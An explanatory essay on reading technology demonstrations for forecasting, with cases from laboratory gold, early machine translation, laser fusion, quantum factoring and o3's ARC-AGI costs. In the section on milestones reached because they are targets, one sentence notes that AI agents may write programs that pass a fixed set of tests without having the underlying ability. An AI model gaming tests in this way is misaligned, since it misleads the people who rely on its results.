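# How forecasters should treat AI milestones that are achieved but not yet useful

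## What a demonstration proves and what it leaves open

A demonstration is a public showing or measured test in which a system does a task at least once, under conditions its makers or testers chose. A chess program's win over a grandmaster in an exhibition match is a demonstration, and so is a high score on a set of test questions. Many technologies go through a period when they have been demonstrated but hardly anyone would pay to use them, because they cost too much or fail too often. That period can last months or decades, and for some technologies it never ends. AI companies often announce new demonstrations, and anyone who has to plan around them needs a way to judge what each one implies about the future.

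### Gold from other metals

Nuclear physics supplies an extreme case. An atom with 79 protons in its nucleus is gold, and one with 83 is bismuth. Chemical reactions can't change the number of protons, but a particle accelerator can. In 1980 a group at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, which included the Nobel laureate Glenn Seaborg, fired carbon and neon nuclei into bismuth foils at close to the speed of light. Some collisions removed four protons from a bismuth nucleus, leaving gold. *The Energy Dependence of 209Bi Fragmentation in Relativistic Nuclear Collisions* (Aleklett, Morrissey and colleagues, 1980) lists nine isotopes of gold, all of them radioactive. The paper gives no total amount, but its beam counts, foil thicknesses and yields imply a few billion atoms, or about a picogram (a trillionth of a gram).

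The accelerator cost about $5,000 an hour and the work took about a day, the chemist Walter Loveland recalled in Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*. That makes roughly $120,000 for about a picogram of gold. Seaborg told the Associated Press that gold from this experiment would cost "more than one quadrillion dollars per ounce". At the time, an ounce sold for about $560. His estimate was, if anything, low, because at that rate the experiment's gold would cost a few quintillion dollars an ounce.

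The group thought the result unremarkable. Loveland told Connor Lynch, in *Turning Lead Into Gold*, that it was "relatively routine stuff" until Seaborg noticed that it could pass for the alchemists' dream. The physicist Edwin McMillan had already made gold isotopes in a cyclotron in 1937. Reporters were still excited, a senator known for attacking wasteful research took an interest, and the group dropped the subject.

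A later example comes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. When two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other, the electromagnetic field of one can knock protons and neutrons out of the other, and a lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold. According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, the four main experiments created about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, with a total mass of 29 picograms. Each nucleus lasted a tiny fraction of a second before it hit the wall of the machine and broke up. Nobody observed the gold directly. In *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV*, the ALICE Collaboration (2024) counted the collisions that emitted three protons and at least one neutron, and used a model of the process to link those counts to gold. CERN gives no price, but at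 the peak rate it reports for the ALICE collision point, about 89,000 nuclei a second, making one gram would take about a billion years.

### Four claims that one headline can carry

People who read that a machine has done something may conclude that the feat has been demonstrated, that it is affordable, that it is reliable, or that people are using it. One properly inspected success is enough to show that it has been demonstrated. To judge whether it is affordable, a forecaster needs to know its full cost and the price of the best alternative. To judge whether it is reliable, the forecaster needs results from many attempts, including the failures, on inputs that nobody selected for the demonstration. Evidence that people are using it has to include customers who pay and come back.

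The Berkeley gold was dependable, since another day of beam time would have produced about another picogram. But it was uneconomic, meaning that each success cost more than the best alternative, in this case buying gold from a dealer. OpenAI's o3 model was in a similar position when it solved most of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles at a far higher price than a person would have charged. Other demonstrations are fragile, meaning that they work only on selected inputs, with hidden help, or too seldom for anyone to rely on them. A robot that folds towels only on the table where its engineers set it up is fragile, and driverless cars were fragile for years after they first drove themselves along chosen roads. A deployable capability does a task cheaply and reliably enough that someone would choose it over the alternative in ordinary conditions. Spam filtering has long been deployable, since filters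 sort every message for next to nothing and few people would go back to doing it by hand.

A news story from October 2026 shows how quickly a reader can move from the claim that something has been demonstrated to the claim that it will be useful. Marathon Fusion (2026), a start-up in San Francisco, announced that it had turned mercury into stable gold and had beaten CERN's record "by a factor of 10". Euronews' *Turning mercury into gold?* (2026) reported the claim and asked whether lab-made gold could one day sink the price of mined gold. That question assumes affordable gold sold by the tonne, but the company had claimed only a demonstration. EconoTimes' *Marathon Fusion Claims Mercury-to-Gold Test, but Gives No Yield* (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no yield, purity or cost, and did not identify which CERN figure had been beaten. If that figure was the peak rate at ALICE,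 making a gram at ten times that rate would still take about a hundred million years.

The company's much larger figure, two tonnes of gold a year, comes from a simulation of a power plant with a gigawatt of thermal output. The reactor it is building has a fusion power of one kilowatt, and the company said in its announcement that it is building it for medical isotopes. Even if the simulation is right, matching the roughly 3,670 tonnes that miners produced in 2025 would take about 1,800 such power plants.

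Whether a result is useful also depends on how much of it the user needs. Physicists at the University of California once turned gold into mercury, the reverse of what alchemists attempted, even though gold is worth more per ounce. Time's *Inverted Alchemy* reported that they had "turned a scientific profit". They had made a single isotope, mercury-198, whose light promised a better standard of length than the cadmium lamp that laboratories had used since 1893. A standard of length needs very little mercury, so the price per ounce hardly mattered.

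A claim that an AI capability has been demonstrated usually rests on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Increasingly, the systems being tested are agents, which are AI models that work through many steps by themselves using tools such as a code editor or a browser. An agent given a bug report might find the fault, rewrite the code and run the tests. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a task such as this repair, and it excludes the cost of training the model.

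Benchmark results often omit what the work cost. The research organisation METR publishes widely read graphs of the length of software task that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The philosopher Toby Ord observed in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that people extend these graphs to predict when agents will do a day's, a week's or a year's work, although the graphs leave out cost. The graphs also mark the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They are therefore good evidence that agents can do such tasks, but weak evidence that an employer could depend on them, and no evidence about whether they are cheaper than an engineer.

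### Two opposite errors

A forecaster can wrongly conclude that a capability has arrived because a demonstration worked, or wrongly dismiss the demonstration because it was very expensive. Both mistakes come from using one of the four claims to decide another.

People who treat a demonstration as proof that a technology is already useful act too soon. Anyone who sold gold in 1980 because of the news from Berkeley gave up a good asset for no reason. An employer who stops training junior programmers after watching an agent fix one bug may find, a year later, that the work still needs them. Over time, people who have heard several false announcements also become less likely to take the next one seriously, even though it may be real.

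People who dismiss a demonstration lose time they could have used to prepare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* recalls that when ChatGPT appeared, "dismissiveness about language models was more the norm than the exception", though this is one writer's recollection. Better evidence comes from a survey that asked people to predict AI benchmark scores for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was close on most of them. On FrontierMath, for example, it was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The two clear misses were both too low. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a set of challenges in hacking, a field where being caught unprepared can be expensive, the forecast was 62% and the best system reached 82%. These are all benchmark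 scores, though, and people who can predict what AI will be shown to do may still be poor at predicting what anyone will pay for.

Whether it is worse to overrate or underrate a demonstration depends on the decision. A hospital that waits an extra year to buy a useful tool loses a year of benefit but can still buy it. A software company that learns a year late that AI agents can find security flaws in its code may already have had its customers' data stolen. The two can reasonably respond differently to the same demonstration, but they should not need different estimates of how likely the capability is to arrive.

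### Why an existence proof carries no date

An existence proof is a demonstration that someone takes as evidence for one claim only, that the task is possible at all. The Berkeley experiment is an existence proof for making gold out of bismuth. The limits of such a proof are easiest to see if the forecast is split in two:

P(in use by year T) = P(possible) × P(in use by year T, given that it is possible)

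An existence proof raises the first factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. If the second factor is 20%, a forecaster who had thought the task almost certainly impossible, and gave the first factor 10%, raises their forecast from 2% to 20%. A forecaster who was already 95% sure that the task was possible goes only from 19% to 20%. Nuclear chemists in 1980 were like the second forecaster. McMillan had made gold 43 years earlier, so Seaborg's announcement contained almost no news for them.

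To estimate a date, a forecaster also needs a rate of change, which a single demonstration doesn't provide. By Seaborg's figure, the Berkeley gold cost about 1.8 trillion times the market price. If the market price had stayed constant, a cost that fell tenfold every year would have closed that gap in a little over 12 years. A cost that halved every year would have taken about 41 years, until roughly 2021, and a cost that did not fall would never have closed it.

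The method that eventually makes something cheap may also have little in common with the one that first demonstrated it. David Morrissey, who worked on the 1980 experiment, told Scientific American that the energy and money spent on making gold "will always far exceed the output of gold atoms". Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025), in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, agree that this is true of accelerators. Their proposal, the basis of Marathon Fusion's simulation, instead uses neutrons from a power plant that fuses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one fast neutron, which the plant needs to breed new tritium from lithium. Some neutrons are always lost, so the plant also needs a layer of material in which one fast neutron knocks loose another. Designers usually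 choose beryllium, lead or lithium for that layer. If it contains mercury-198 instead, the same collisions produce mercury-197, which decays into stable gold with a half-life of about 64 hours. The plant needs those collisions anyway, so making the gold adds little cost.

If that is right, "always" was too strong. But nobody has built a fusion power plant, so a forecast of cheap gold by this route is mostly a forecast of fusion power. The Berkeley result has no bearing on that. Fusion has its own gap between what physicists have shown and what anyone can afford. Physicists have long rated fusion experiments by Q, the energy the reactions release divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. A good Q alone does not establish that a plant would be viable. *Researchers propose 'economic Q' metric for judging fusion power plant viability* (Banks, 2026) describes a framework of ten parameters for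 judging that.

The best-known existence proof in AI is the human brain. It shows that a physical object can have general intelligence, which is a fair reply to the claim that no machine could ever think. But the same evidence was available in 1950, 1990 and 2020, and it didn't indicate when anyone would build such a machine. Evolution also produced the brain by a route that engineers are not following. Some people add the mathematical argument that a large enough neural network can approximate any well-behaved function, so some network must approximate whatever the brain computes. That is also an existence proof, but it provides no method for finding the network and no estimate of how hard it would be to find.

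Expected dates for artificial general intelligence moved enough in 2026 that 80,000 Hours made an episode about them, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Its reading list includes a quarterly update from a group of forecasters, an index of AI chip prices, and a post about how much more productive an AI model had made the staff of the company that built it. The evidence about speed and price had changed, but the human brain's proof that general intelligence is possible had not.

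After seeing a demonstration, a forecaster can therefore first establish exactly what the system did and under what conditions, then work out what each success cost and how fast that cost is likely to fall. The next step is to estimate how reliable the system must be for the task, how long it will take to become that reliable, and what else stands in the way of its use, such as laws or buyers' habits. It also helps to find out who, if anyone, can use the system as it is. The forecaster is then ready to write down a precise question and give it a probability.

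## Establishing what was actually shown

An announcement usually gives the result of a demonstration but leaves out much of how it was achieved. A forecaster can learn most of what they need to know by asking six questions.

1. Who chose the inputs? If the makers picked the sentences, numbers or rooms that the system had to deal with, a success is weak evidence about any others.
2. How many attempts did it take? A system that works one time in 20 has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64), and a promotional video needs only one success.
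3. What did people do behind the scenes? They may have cleaned up the inputs, corrected the outputs, steered the machine by remote control or solved part of the problem beforehand.
4. Did the makers build the system for this test? If so, it may do nothing else well. Training can have the same effect as design, which is why it matters that OpenAI trained o3 on public ARC puzzles.
5. How did the judges score success? It helps to ask whether a much worse system, or a random guess, would have passed.
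6. What does the headline measure leave out? Cost and speed are common omissions, and so is the share of real work that resembles the test.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Newspapers across the United States carried the story, many on the front page. According to a press report that Hutchins (1994) reproduces, the sentences had become good English "without human intervention".

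That was true of the run itself, but people had done a great deal beforehand. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs how the system worked. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, and the linguist Paul Garvin chose a little over 60 sentences. Most were short statements about organic chemistry, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal", and many were variants of one another. None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. The dictionary covered only the words in these sentences and had 250 entries, counting stems and endings separately. The program had six rules for choosing between translations and ordering the words.

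Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents. Where there were two, the program picked one by checking a numerical code on a neighbouring entry. The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose "angle" when it found the code on the ending *-a*. That choice follows Russian grammar, so it would have worked in other sentences too. Other codes suited only one sentence. The verb *yavlyayetsya* was translated as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on the word before it. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears", because in one sentence Vladimir appears for work late in the morning. He gave "compounds" the code for "constitutes" to suit a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, although the subject of that sentence is "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". If someone had added the word for "director" and typed in the Russian for "Vladimir is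 the director", the translation would have begun "Vladimir appears".

The number of attempts matters less here than usual, because the program would have translated a given sentence the same way every time. But Dostert's team had built it for these sentences and could not extend it. The Georgetown researchers examined the 1954 coding to see if they could build on it, and abandoned it within months. A Soviet team that began work later that year made a system almost as small, with 952 English words, but its dictionary recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, so the team could add new subjects.

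Hutchins describes the demonstration as a "showcase" meant to attract attention and money, but he does not call it a fraud. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated other chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns. The showcase succeeded, and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for further research at Georgetown, with about $400,000 over the first three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. A clearer case of deception came in 1961 at a conference in Teddington, England, where a group led by a former Georgetown researcher showed excellent translations from the newspaper Pravda, then refused to try the system on any other Russian text.

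The 1954 forecasts went well beyond the evidence. Dostert said that electronic translation in important fields might be a fact in "five, perhaps three, years", and that 100 rules would govern a vocabulary of 20,000 words. He was more careful about the present. He compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk, and warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. The 60 chosen sentences could not support a date, because they didn't show how many new rules the next thousand sentences would need, or how often a new rule would spoil a translation that had been correct.

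### What the ALPAC committee found

Ten years later the government agencies that had paid for the research wanted independent advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. By then the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, in the sense of useful output without human editing, and that none was "in immediate prospect". When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct them, and correcting them took slightly longer and cost more than translating from scratch.

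Unlike the 1954 reporters, the committee also had data on how well people could read machine translations. In one study, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for translations by human contractors. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for translations that experts judged better.

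ALPAC printed samples from four mid-1960s systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration. The older sentences were easier to read. One of the newer systems, essentially Georgetown's, translated "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". The committee was right to call the early results "deceptively encouraging", but its comparison was unfair to the later systems. As Hutchins points out, the 1954 program had to translate only sentences its makers had designed it for, whereas the later ones had to translate an article on space biology that nobody had chosen to suit them. A researcher who saw only the outputs could conclude that the field had gone backwards, when the test had become much harder.

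When Nelson (1967) described the ALPAC report in *Science*, only a few American institutions had machine translation projects. Yet the report had also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. Yngve would not guess when, because the field lacked basic knowledge, but he expected better computers to make it economical once it was possible.

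That turned out to be about right. People first used rule-based systems for narrow tasks. From 1977, for example, one translated Canadian weather forecasts, which use few words and repeat the same constructions. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put a free rule-based translator on the web. Mass use followed the launch of Google Translate in 2006, 52 years after the demonstration in New York, and by 2016 the service had more than 500 million users.

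Google's method had almost nothing in common with Garvin's codes. The program learned from millions of sentences that people had translated, such as United Nations records. It estimated which phrases in one language usually match which phrases in another, then looked for the most likely translation of a new sentence. In 2016 Google began to replace this method with neural networks, which also learn from translated text but process whole sentences. Both methods needed computing power and digital text that nobody had in 1954. A forecaster at the demonstration would have done better to ask when both would be available than how fast linguists could write rules.

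### A fusion gain above one

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder's walls give off X-rays, which crush a capsule, about two millimetres across, of deuterium and tritium until some of the nuclei fuse. On 5 December 2022 the beams delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules. The ratio of the two, called the target gain, was about 1.5, and no laboratory had reached a gain above one before.

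This result holds up much better than the translation demonstration. The physicists measured the energy directly and used a definition of success that a National Research Council committee set in 1997. Success was rare at first, though. NIF had missed a 2012 deadline for ignition. A shot in August 2021 came close, with 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.92 megajoules of laser light, but none of the repeats in the following months matched it. After December 2022, nearly eight months passed before a second shot reached a gain above one, releasing 3.88 megajoules. The record then rose to 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and to 8.6 in April 2025, when the laser delivered 2.08 megajoules and the gain passed four.

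The gain excludes most of the energy needed to run the laser, which draws about 300 megajoules of electricity from the grid to deliver its two megajoules of light. The December 2022 shot released 3.15 megajoules, enough to bring about nine litres of water to the boil. That was about 1% of the electricity used, and the April 2025 shot returned about 3%.

A power station would also have to turn the heat into electricity. To supply enough for its own laser, it needs

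target gain × laser efficiency × heat-to-electricity efficiency ≥ 1

NIF's laser turns about 0.7% of its electricity into light on the target, and a good steam plant turns about 40% of its heat into electricity. At those efficiencies, a plant would need a gain of about 360 just to run its own laser, with nothing left over to sell. A 10% efficient laser would cut the required gain to 25. NIF also fires only roughly one shot a day, whereas designs for laser fusion plants typically call for around ten a second, which would use up nearly a million targets a day.

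The claim "more energy out than in" can be true or false for the same shot, depending on which energy counts as "in". In late 2013, NIF produced about 17 kilojoules of fusion energy from fuel that had absorbed roughly 10. Some news reports treated this as a breakthrough in energy production, but the gain was less than 0.01 by the measure used in 2022.

The 2022 result was still important. Physicists had doubted whether the fusion reactions in such a capsule could heat the surrounding fuel enough to spread, and the shot showed that they could. Once the reactions spread, they heat more fuel and cause more reactions, so small improvements can raise the output a great deal. That is how the yield nearly tripled by 2025 with almost the same laser energy. A forecaster could reasonably raise an estimate of the gains that laser fusion will reach. But a forecast for a power station depends on whether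 anyone can build an efficient laser that fires ten times a second and make the targets cheaply, and the shots tested neither. NIF's designers had little reason to work on either problem, because the United States built the facility mainly to study nuclear weapons without testing them.

### Factoring 15 and 21

Much of the internet's security has rested on RSA, an encryption method that anyone could break by finding the two prime factors of a given large number. Ordinary computers using known methods would take far too long to do this for the 2,048-bit numbers in common use, which have about 617 digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way to do it on a quantum computer, which calculates with qubits, quantum objects that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Since then the obvious way to show progress has been to factor a number with Shor's algorithm. A group at IBM factored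 15 this way in 2001, and another group reported factoring 21 in 2012.

The algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 15 and keep the remainders. These run 2, 4, 8, 1 and then repeat, so the period is four. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2², or 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For larger numbers, the neighbours are rarely the factors themselves, but they often share a factor with the original number, which an ordinary computer can extract quickly. The quantum computer finds the period, which is the hard part when the number is large.

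Someone who already knows the factors can choose a number that makes the hard part trivial. The powers of 8, divided by 21, leave the remainders 8, 1, 8, 1, so the period is only two. The neighbours of 8 are 7, which is a factor of 21, and 9, which shares the other factor, 3. Choosing 8 on purpose means looking for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 and is one short of a multiple of 3, which requires knowing 7 and 3. Someone factoring 21 might pick 8 by luck, but the chance of a similarly lucky pick for a 2,048-bit number is practically zero.

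In *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer*, Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013) showed that, with a base chosen in this way, two qubits are enough to "factor" any product of two different odd primes. They did it for a number with 20,000 digits. Experimenters had described such shortcuts as "compiling" the algorithm, as a programmer compiles code for a particular machine. Smolin and his co-authors objected that it is "not legitimate for a compiler to know the answer". According to Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records*, the experiments with 15 and 21 also used compiled forms, which cut the number of qubits from 8 and 10 to 2.

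Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a parody paper in which they matched the quantum factoring records with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog called Scribble. Scribble's owner got him to bark three times, which gave a factor of both 15 and 21, and then five times, which gave a factor of 35, a number that a quantum experiment had failed to factor in 2019.

The home computer, a Commodore VIC-20, factored the 2,048-bit RSA numbers that a 2024 paper claimed to have factored with a D-Wave machine. In all ten examples, the two primes differed by only 2 or 6. If *x* is the number halfway between them and *d* is 1 or 3, their product is *x*² − *d*². Adding 1 or 9 therefore gives the perfect square *x*², and its square root gives the primes, *x* − *d* and *x* + *d*. This took about 16.5 seconds per number on an emulated VIC-20. Real RSA software picks its primes at random from an enormous range,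 so it would practically never produce such a pair.

The paper ends with serious rules for a fair test, which settle several of the six questions in advance. A third party multiplies two random primes of 64 or 128 bits and discards the primes. The experimenters receive only the product, may not use an ordinary computer to make the problem easier, and must factor ten different numbers.

Craig Gidney, who works on quantum algorithms, counts the 2001 factoring of 15 as real, though he considers 15 an unusually easy number to factor (*Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, 2025). Shor's algorithm multiplies by a series of constants, and for 15, starting from 2, they are 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Multiplying by 1 takes no work, and multiplying by 4 requires only swapping some bits. For 21 the constants are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, and none is 1. The circuit for 15 needs about 20 operations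 that link two qubits, while Gidney's circuit for 21 needs 2,405. As far as Gidney knew in August 2025, every experiment that had reported factoring 21 relied on simplifications equivalent to knowing the factors.

### What serious estimates say about breaking RSA

The size of the largest number factored is a poor gauge of quantum computers' progress since 2001, because factoring a useful number requires a machine that corrects its own errors. As Gidney (2026) explains in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, current quantum computers make about one error per thousand operations, and breaking RSA takes billions of operations. Error correction closes the gap by spreading each dependable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. Until it works on a large scale, the hardware can get much better without changing the factoring record. In 1996, for example, the error rate was around one in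 ten.

The better evidence comes from resource estimates, which calculate how large a machine would have to be to factor a 2,048-bit number. In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take about 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) used a better algorithm to cut the number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) stayed under a million qubits and shortened the running time to 2.7 days. Another circuit in that paper would take 16 hours with 3.2 million qubits.

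Estimates for other kinds of hardware are lower still. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) describes a design that links several smaller machines. The lowest figures come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026). Its main design needs 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, and a slower version needs 21,188 qubits and about eight days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that strongly resist bit flips (a 0 becoming a 1 or the reverse), one of the two main types of error. The estimate assumes that each qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the authors work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits, so the assumptions deserve a close look.

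No one has built any of these machines, so the estimates are calculations that depend on assumptions about hardware. But the estimated requirements have fallen sharply. Pappalardo and colleagues multiply the number of qubits by the running time and find that this product has fallen by a factor of about 100,000 in fifteen years. The factoring record doesn't reflect the size of the machine needed to break RSA, or the size and error rate of the machines that exist, so a forecaster has to follow both of these separately.

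The specialists disagree about which test would be informative in the meantime. Gutmann and Neuhaus want to see a quantum computer factor products of 128 or 256 bits. Gidney would rather track error correction, for example whether a logical qubit becomes more reliable as engineers add physical qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues object that factoring a 128-bit number lets a machine skip parts of the full computation. They propose solving a 512-bit discrete logarithm, a related problem that uses all the parts and would take 6,656 cat qubits about 21 minutes. Ordinary computers can already solve it, but a quantum computer that did so would have demonstrated every component that an attack on RSA needs.

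### Milestones that people reach because they are targets

A badly chosen test can mislead even when everyone follows the rules. In 2025 the company Project Eleven offered one bitcoin to whoever solved the largest problem with Shor's algorithm on an existing quantum computer. In April 2026 it awarded the prize to Giancarlo Lelli for recovering a 15-bit key from elliptic-curve cryptography, the kind that protects Bitcoin, and called the result the largest public demonstration of its type. The programmer Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer in the winning code with random numbers and got indistinguishable results. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* reports that Bitcoin developers reproduced the result on home computers within hours.

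A 15-bit key has at most 32,768 possible values, and an ordinary computer can check each guess immediately, so about 23,000 random guesses give an even chance of finding it. Gidney had turned down an invitation to enter a year earlier, partly because luck would matter more than the machine. Gidney found no fault with the winning circuit's design, but the circuit gave the right answer for the wrong reason, and the judges had not checked whether the method failed when it should. The organisers accepted the criticism the day after Gidney published it.

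When a milestone brings money or publicity, people look for the easiest way to reach it. Reaching it is good evidence of the useful ability if the easiest way requires that ability, but if there is an easier way without it, someone will probably find it. In *Factoring the largest number ever with a quantum computer* (2020), a joke post about factoring records, Gidney observed that researchers had stopped waiting for better hardware and begun inventing better tricks. This can happen without cheating. NIF's milestone was based on comparing fusion energy with the energy of the laser light, so its physicists could reach it honestly with a laser that wastes more than 99% of its electricity. The same concern applies to programs that AI agents write to pass a fixed set of tests.

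A forecaster can allow for this by working out the easiest way to pass a test before judging what a pass would mean. If that way doesn't require the useful ability, the forecaster should predict an earlier date for the milestone than for the ability. A field can also advance for years without passing a famous test. Google and Cloudflare, for example, did not wait for a quantum computer to factor 21 before speeding up their move to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break.

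## Working out what one success costs

Once a forecaster knows what a system did, the next step is to work out what it would cost to get the same result again. This is usually more than the price of one attempt, because some attempts fail and somebody has to find out which.

### The basic sum

Suppose that an attempt costs *c*, checking its result costs *v*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent of one another, it takes 1/*p* of them on average to get one success, so a success rate of one in five means five attempts. The user pays for an attempt and a check each time. A success therefore costs

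(*c* + *v*) / *p*

The AI is cheaper if this comes to less than *h*, the price of having a person do the task. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula without the checking cost and compares the result with a human expert's fee.

For example, a model might draft a contract for $1, and a lawyer might charge $20 to check the draft or $100 to write the contract from scratch. If half of the drafts are good, each good one costs $21 ÷ 0.5 = $42. If only one in five is good, each good one costs $105, and it would be cheaper to have the lawyer write the contract. The break-even success rate is (*c* + *v*)/*h*, or 21%. Halving the price of the model would lower that only to 20.5%, but halving the cost of checking would lower it to 11%.

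The cost ratio is the AI's cost for a task divided by a person's cost for the same task. In this example, it is 0.42 when half of the drafts are good and 1.05 when a fifth are.

The formula works only if the check catches every failure, since a missed one can cost far more than the attempt. Trying again must also help. A score of 50% could mean that the model has an even chance with every contract, or that it always succeeds with half of them and never with the rest. In the second case retrying is pointless, so the client should try once and pass the failures to the lawyer. That costs $21 for every contract plus $100 for half of them, which averages $71 per contract instead of $42. A forecaster can tell the two cases apart only from repeated runs on the same tasks.

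Checking a model's work can take much longer than the attempt. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, estimates savings on 220 tasks for an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the job by hand if no draft is good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 speeds up the expert by a factor of 1.12 with one try and 1.39 with repeated tries. The benchmark's announcement had mentioned a factor of 100, but that counted only the time the model takes to write a draft.

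Those low figures assume that an expert who gets a bad draft starts again from scratch. If every bad draft were trivial to fix, the work could go up to 3.56 times as fast. Reviewing a draft takes 27% of the time the expert would need for the whole task, so even instant drafts that always passed would make the work only about 3.7 times as fast.

Many published comparisons give only the cost of an attempt. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 a task, while an agent cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with another. The paper describes this as a saving of 90% to 96% once the agents' work is good enough. If checking were free, the more expensive agent would break even at a success rate of 10%. If checking took 27% of a person's time, as it did on GDPval, it would add about $6.70 a task, and the same agent would have to succeed 37% of the time to break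 even.

### What o3 paid for its ARC score

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed its o3 model, which solved most of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark on which earlier language models had scored poorly. GPT-4o, released the same year, had scored 5%. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

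ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the preview on 100 private puzzles and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At OpenAI's request, it used two settings. In the cheaper one, the model made 6 separate tries at each puzzle and scored 75.7%, at a cost ARC Prize now puts at $26 a puzzle. In the other, it made 1,024 tries and scored 87.5%, at $4,560 a puzzle. Dividing these costs by the scores gives about $34 and $5,200 for each puzzle solved.

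ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. A solved puzzle cost o3 roughly 1,000 times that with 1,024 samples, but about seven times with 6 samples. Coverage at the time focused on the larger figure. heise online's *OpenAI o3*, for instance, mentioned "thousands of US dollars" per task. Readers of such reports could easily conclude that the ability was far from affordable, although o3 had reached most of its score for less than 1% of the cost.

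The extra samples were very poor value, raising the score by 11.8 points and the bill for 100 puzzles by about $453,000, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. Erol and colleagues also found that on other benchmarks, techniques such as majority voting among many answers rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the expense. When an announcement gives results for several levels of spending, the cheapest level with a useful score is usually the best guide to when people will start using the system.

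ARC Prize compared o3's price with that of human work. It said that o3 "wouldn't quite be economical yet", but advised readers to plan for such abilities to become competitive on price fairly soon. The price of reaching the same score later fell steeply.

### How the estimate changed

The $4,560 figure is ARC Prize's third estimate. The organisation knew how many tokens the model had used (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), but OpenAI had not set a price for o3. ARC Prize therefore had to use another model's price, and it changed its choice of model twice.

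| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 (o1-pro) | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $26 | $4,560 |

The first estimate for the 1,024-sample setting, from Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, implies a price of about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, and news reports put the new cost at around $30,000 per puzzle. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer match because of the amount of computation involved, but that "this is still a proxy". In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, and the estimate fell by a factor of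 more than seven.

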